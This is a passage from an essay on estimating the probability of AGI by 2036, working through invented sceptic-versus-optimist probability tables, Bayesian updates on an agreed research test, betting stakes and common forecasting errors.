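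Bouchard's 95% raises a similar problem. If it means a 5% chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong, the total probability of AGI by 2032 stays below 0.1% only if AGI by then has less than a 2% chance when the reasoning is wrong. Bouchard may believe that, but then the confidence comes from something other than the post's arguments.

The commenter's reasoning has a weakness too. The commenter suggested starting near 50% for the chance that a new approach takes seven years or less, because some things in AI take less time and others take more. But that is equally true of three years or 20, and the probability can't be 50% for all of them.

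On the whole, the commenter was right that the evidence didn't support 0.1%, though Bouchard may well be right about 2032. Bouchard's case against LLMs matters most for the 2036 question, but this part of the exchange didn't test it because the commenter already agreed that LLMs would fail.

### Estimates for the four readings

Bouchard disliked making up probabilities because readers take them too literally. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a similar objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against its launch had no large statistical trials to rely on. People who manage risks often have to use rough, contested numbers based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use invented numbers, as long as everyone can see where they enter the calculation.

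Two probabilities are enough to show most of the disagreement about the 2036 question: the probability that a given kind of system could ever meet the threshold, and the probability that, if it could, developers will achieve this before 2036 at an acceptable price. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Meaning of "today's LLMs" | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Models that exist now | 0.5% × 20% = 0.1% | 5% × 50% = 2.5% |
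| Same recipe, larger | 3% × 20% = 0.6% | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| Modified recipe | 25% × 20% = 5% | 80% × 50% = 40% |
| System with an LLM in it | 40% × 20% = 8% | 90% × 50% = 45% |

The sceptic's 3% for larger models already includes the chance that she is wrong. She is 95% sure that a model with frozen parameters can't learn a job well enough from notes. In the 5% case where it can, she gives larger models a 60% chance of eventually succeeding, so her estimate is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. She gives a modified recipe 25% because she doubts that anyone can make a model learn continually without forgetting. The optimist thinks long contexts may be enough, and if they aren't, an added module probably will be.

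They also disagree about timing. The sceptic cites how slowly self-driving cars spread after the first demonstrations and the poor research decisions that agents made in the NeurIPS experiment. The optimist cites METR's time horizons and expects AI to speed up the research.

Swapping one input at a time shows where the sceptic and the optimist disagree. For larger models, her estimate rises from 0.6% to 8% if she adopts only his first number, but to just 1.5% if she adopts only his second. They therefore disagree mainly about whether size can ever be enough. For a system that includes an LLM, adopting only his first number would raise her estimate from 8% to 18%, and adopting only his second would raise it to 20%. The two inputs matter about equally here, so a debate about what LLMs can never do would miss half the disagreement.

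A reader with different inputs may find a different cause using the same method. The method also shows which evidence would be most useful. Tests of whether notes can replace learning would do most to settle the dispute about larger models. For complete systems, it would help just as much to measure how quickly good performance spreads from software to work that is hard to check.

Finally, the sceptic must decide how much weight to give other people's opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights", based on their own view of the evidence, from their credence "all things considered", which also takes account of what equally well-informed people think. After talking to several optimists she respects, the sceptic might move from 8% to 12% for complete systems. The essay recommends publishing the "by my lights" number because it helps others more.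 Anyone who averaged people's "all things considered" numbers would count the same opinions several times.

### Lines and bets

An estimate is more useful if the person making it says in advance what would change it. Carlini suggests several things a sceptic might say LLMs will never do. One is to learn a new board game just from its rules, or a new programming language just from its manual. Another is to produce anything better than the best example in their training data. He thought models could partly do both by March 2025. For example, LLMs trained on chess games between weak players had learned to play better than any of those players. The claim he found hardest to dismiss was that LLMs can't create new knowledge, but he couldn't state it precisely, since most new ideas apply old ones to new problems.

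He also asks people who say LLMs don't understand anything to write down the *minimum* demonstration that would impress them. Settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, is a poor choice because it would impress everyone, and a model's failure to do it would tell us almost nothing. Carlini offered to write a paper with anyone who could name tasks that people find trivial but no model would solve in the near future, and he gave the models a 70% chance of winning.

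His own test for rapid progress was less useful. He said he would become much more sceptical if no one showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. But he noted in the same essay that reinforcement learning already did almost exactly that, so passing the test couldn't change many minds.

Bouchard named better ones. In the October 2025 post, Bouchard predicted that LLMs would fail if asked to play a video game they had never seen, such as one that had just come out. In the discussion, Bouchard also agreed that if an LLM could read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs when asked, that would count as a novel idea.

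Less than a year later, Astra got through most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Neither result settles the matter, since the games are much simpler than most commercial ones and people had posed the mathematical problem. But both results are closer to Bouchard's lines than a reader of the post would have expected. To avoid arguments, Bouchard would have needed to name the game, say how much help the model could have and choose someone to check the proofs.

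People have to settle such details before they can bet. The ten requirements Marcus cited against Astra come from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Forrester complains that some of them describe superintelligence, which shows how a bet's wording limits what it can prove. Marcus wins if systems meet too few of the requirements, but an AGI by some weaker definition might still exist.

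The table of estimates shows which stakes would suit both sides. For a system with an LLM in it, the sceptic puts the probability at 8% and the optimist at 45%. Suppose the sceptic sells the optimist a ticket for 25 dollars that pays 100 dollars if the answer is "yes". The sceptic expects to gain 25 − 8 = 17 dollars, and the optimist expects to gain 45 − 25 = 20. If one of them refused the bet, it would suggest that this person doesn't quite believe their own number, but there can be other reasons to refuse. The money would be tied up for nine years, and a dollar may be worth much more or much less in a world with AGI. Bets on nearer events avoid most of these problems.

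### One update, worked through

Suppose the sceptic and the optimist agree on a test to be held by the end of 2028. Agents that run on an LLM receive the central questions of ten unpublished research papers, as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Each agent writes a paper, and reviewers assess these papers alongside ten written by people, without knowing which are which. The agents pass if the reviewers accept at least three of their papers.

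The two then agree on an estimated 60% chance of a pass if the answer to the 2036 question will be "yes", and a 15% chance if it will be "no". These numbers are invented too. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.15 = 4, so it multiplies the odds by four. A failure has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.85, or about 0.47, so it roughly halves them.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
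| Sceptic | 8% | 26% | 4% |
| Optimist | 45% | 77% | 28% |

The sceptic's odds before the test are 8:92. A pass raises them to 32:92, a probability of 32/124, or 26%. The optimist's odds rise from 45:55 to 180:55. They still disagree, but each has moved by an amount they accepted before knowing the result. A sceptic who dismisses a pass as a trick, or an optimist who ignores a failure because newer models are coming, breaks that agreement.

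Before the test, the sceptic should expect her estimate to average 8% afterwards. By her own numbers, the agents have a 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.15 = 18.6% chance of passing. Her estimate would be 26% after a pass and 4% after a failure, and the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each result, is 8%, apart from rounding. If she expected the test to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

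### Common errors

Several mistakes can spoil an estimate even when the arithmetic is right:

- *Using the same evidence twice.* The sceptic and the optimist already knew about Astra's game scores when they chose their inputs, so they can't use those scores to update the result.
- *Changing the question.* Someone may start with a probability for larger models of the same kind and then raise it because an LLM with a code interpreter did well. That result is mainly evidence about complete systems.
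- *Dividing only one side's story into steps.* A sceptic who lists ten things that must go right for LLMs should also consider what has to happen for "no" to be correct. Every company would have to fail with every modification for nine years, unless something stopped them from trying.
- *Treating ignorance as a number.* "Nobody knows" doesn't mean 50%, and it doesn't mean zero either.
- *Noticing only successes.* If a forecaster would raise the estimate when a model crosses a line, they have to lower it when the date passes and no model has.
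- *Reporting too many digits.* The sceptic's 8% is the product of two guesses. If each could reasonably be half as large again, the answer could be 18%, so "roughly 10%" describes her view better than "8.0%".
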